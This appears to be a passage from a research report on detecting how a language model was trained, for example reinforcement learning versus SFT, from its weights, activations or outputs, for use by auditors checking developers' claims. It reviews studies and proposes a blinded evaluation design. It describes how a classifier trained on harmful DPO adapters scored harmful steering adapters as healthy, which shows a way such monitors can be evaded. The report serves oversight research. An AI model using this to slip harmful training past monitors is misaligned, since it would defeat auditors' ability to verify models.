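*Classifying the classifier* (2020) showed that a classifier given a small fraction of a neural network's weights could infer much about how the network was trained. The initialisation was among the easiest properties to recognise, followed by the activation function and the optimiser, and all three were generally easier to identify than the training data. A classifier trained on typical SFT and reinforcement-learning models could therefore learn to rely on their usual optimiser settings, and would then fail on a model with unusual ones.

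*Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) is the closest published test for language models. It used 38 LoRA adapters for a 3B Llama model. Ten came from SFT on acceptable answers. Most of the others came from DPO with the preferences reversed, which taught the model to be harmful or unhelpful, or from activation steering, which builds an adapter from differences in the model's activations without gradient training. A simple classifier then sorted the adapters using the size, rank and directions of each update.

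Paul measured success by AUC, the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen adapter from the target group a higher score than one from outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was 1.00 for telling the SFT adapters from the rest and for telling apart every pair of categories. The size of the update was not enough to identify the objective. In a pilot with six adapters, size alone gave an AUC of 0.275 for separating the two kinds of reversed preference, while measures of rank gave 1.00.

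These perfect scores come from small test sets. The main one had 11 adapters, and a classifier with a true error rate of 24% would classify all 11 correctly about one time in twenty. The DPO adapters also shared a random seed and all their settings apart from the data and number of steps, so those in the test set closely resembled those in the training set. And since SFT and DPO taught opposite behaviour, the classifier could have separated them by method, data or settings.

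When Paul trained the classifier on DPO adapters and tested it on steering adapters, the AUC was 0.00. The classifier scored every steering adapter as healthier than every DPO adapter, although both kinds were built to weaken the model's good behaviour. Paul concludes that a monitor trained on DPO is reliable only for DPO. By the same logic, a classifier trained on GRPO models might fail on another reinforcement-learning method.

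Activations and generated text may identify reinforcement learning better than weights do. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) trained a classifier to recognise the subject of an adapter's training data, and it also worked on datasets it wasn't trained on. Activations and generated text gave a stronger signal than statistics of the weight changes.

None of these studies tests whether a classifier can distinguish on-policy reinforcement learning from SFT in models of unknown origin. No published study appears to have tested this under blinded conditions, so there are no error rates to report.

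### A study that could establish error rates

Such a study would need training runs whose history the organisers know but the people applying the test do not. Existing checkpoints are a useful start. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) uses three open model series (Tülu 3 8B, Tülu 3 70B and OLMo 2), each with checkpoints from before and after every main training stage. It records the exact version of each file, which a study of weight differences should also do. But the three series represent only two base models and two training recipes, so scoring every checkpoint as a separate case would overstate the evidence.

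The organisers would therefore have to train most of the models themselves. A convincing design would include the following:

- **Difficult alternatives.** SFT at low learning rates, SFT on the model's own filtered answers, OPD and distillation from a teacher's text should all appear in large numbers, alongside ordinary SFT.
- **Overlapping settings.** Each method should run with several learning rates, lengths and optimisers, so that none of these gives the method away.
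- **Unfamiliar test models.** The testers should fix their rule and its cut-off on some model families and recipes, then apply it to others without seeing the labels.
- **Realistic evidence.** Some cases should provide the correct starting checkpoint, and others only the pretrained model. Merged adapters, different number formats and later training stages should appear as well.

The most important baseline is a rule that uses only the size of the update. If sparsity, rank and principal overlap are no more accurate than that rule, they are mostly detecting small updates. Another check would be to match supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning runs by update size and see whether these traits still distinguish them.

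Repeated runs would show how much each trait varies by chance. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) does this for activations, comparing the effects of SFT, DPO and GRPO with the differences between reruns of the same training. A control with random rewards would serve a similar purpose to the swapped preferences in DPO, showing which traits appear even when the model has nothing consistent to learn.

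To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 5%, the test would need to produce no false alarms on 59 independent training stages that did not use reinforcement learning, because $0.95^{59} \approx 0.048$. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 299 stages. The stages should use different recipes, not repeated runs of one recipe. The organisers should also report the false-alarm rate separately for each kind of alternative, because a single average would hide a test that works on ordinary supervised fine-tuning but always gives a false alarm on on-policy distillation.

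### What an examiner can conclude now

If the examiner has the correct starting checkpoint and finds a sparse update with low drift, they can fairly conclude that the stage made a small change to the weights. We would expect this from RLVR, but also from most preference tuning, OPD or light SFT. The finding is a good reason to ask the developer about the stage, but not enough to call the statement false. If the examiner has only the pretrained and final models, a dense difference doesn't support the statement either.

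The traits are more useful for checking a detailed account of training than a general denial. Suppose the developer says the stage was 2,000 steps of SFT at a constant learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$, but 90% of the bf16 weights are unchanged. That account would look doubtful, because the distilled students of Piskorz and colleagues kept at most 60% of their weights unchanged after only 150 steps at the same learning rate.

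An examiner could test a developer's account of the training by repeating the described training several times from the same checkpoint, with the same optimiser and number format. If the released update fell far outside the range of the reruns, some part of the account would probably be wrong. The error could be in the learning rate or the number of steps, so the examiner would need training logs, reward code or saved samples to establish whether the developer used reinforcement learning.
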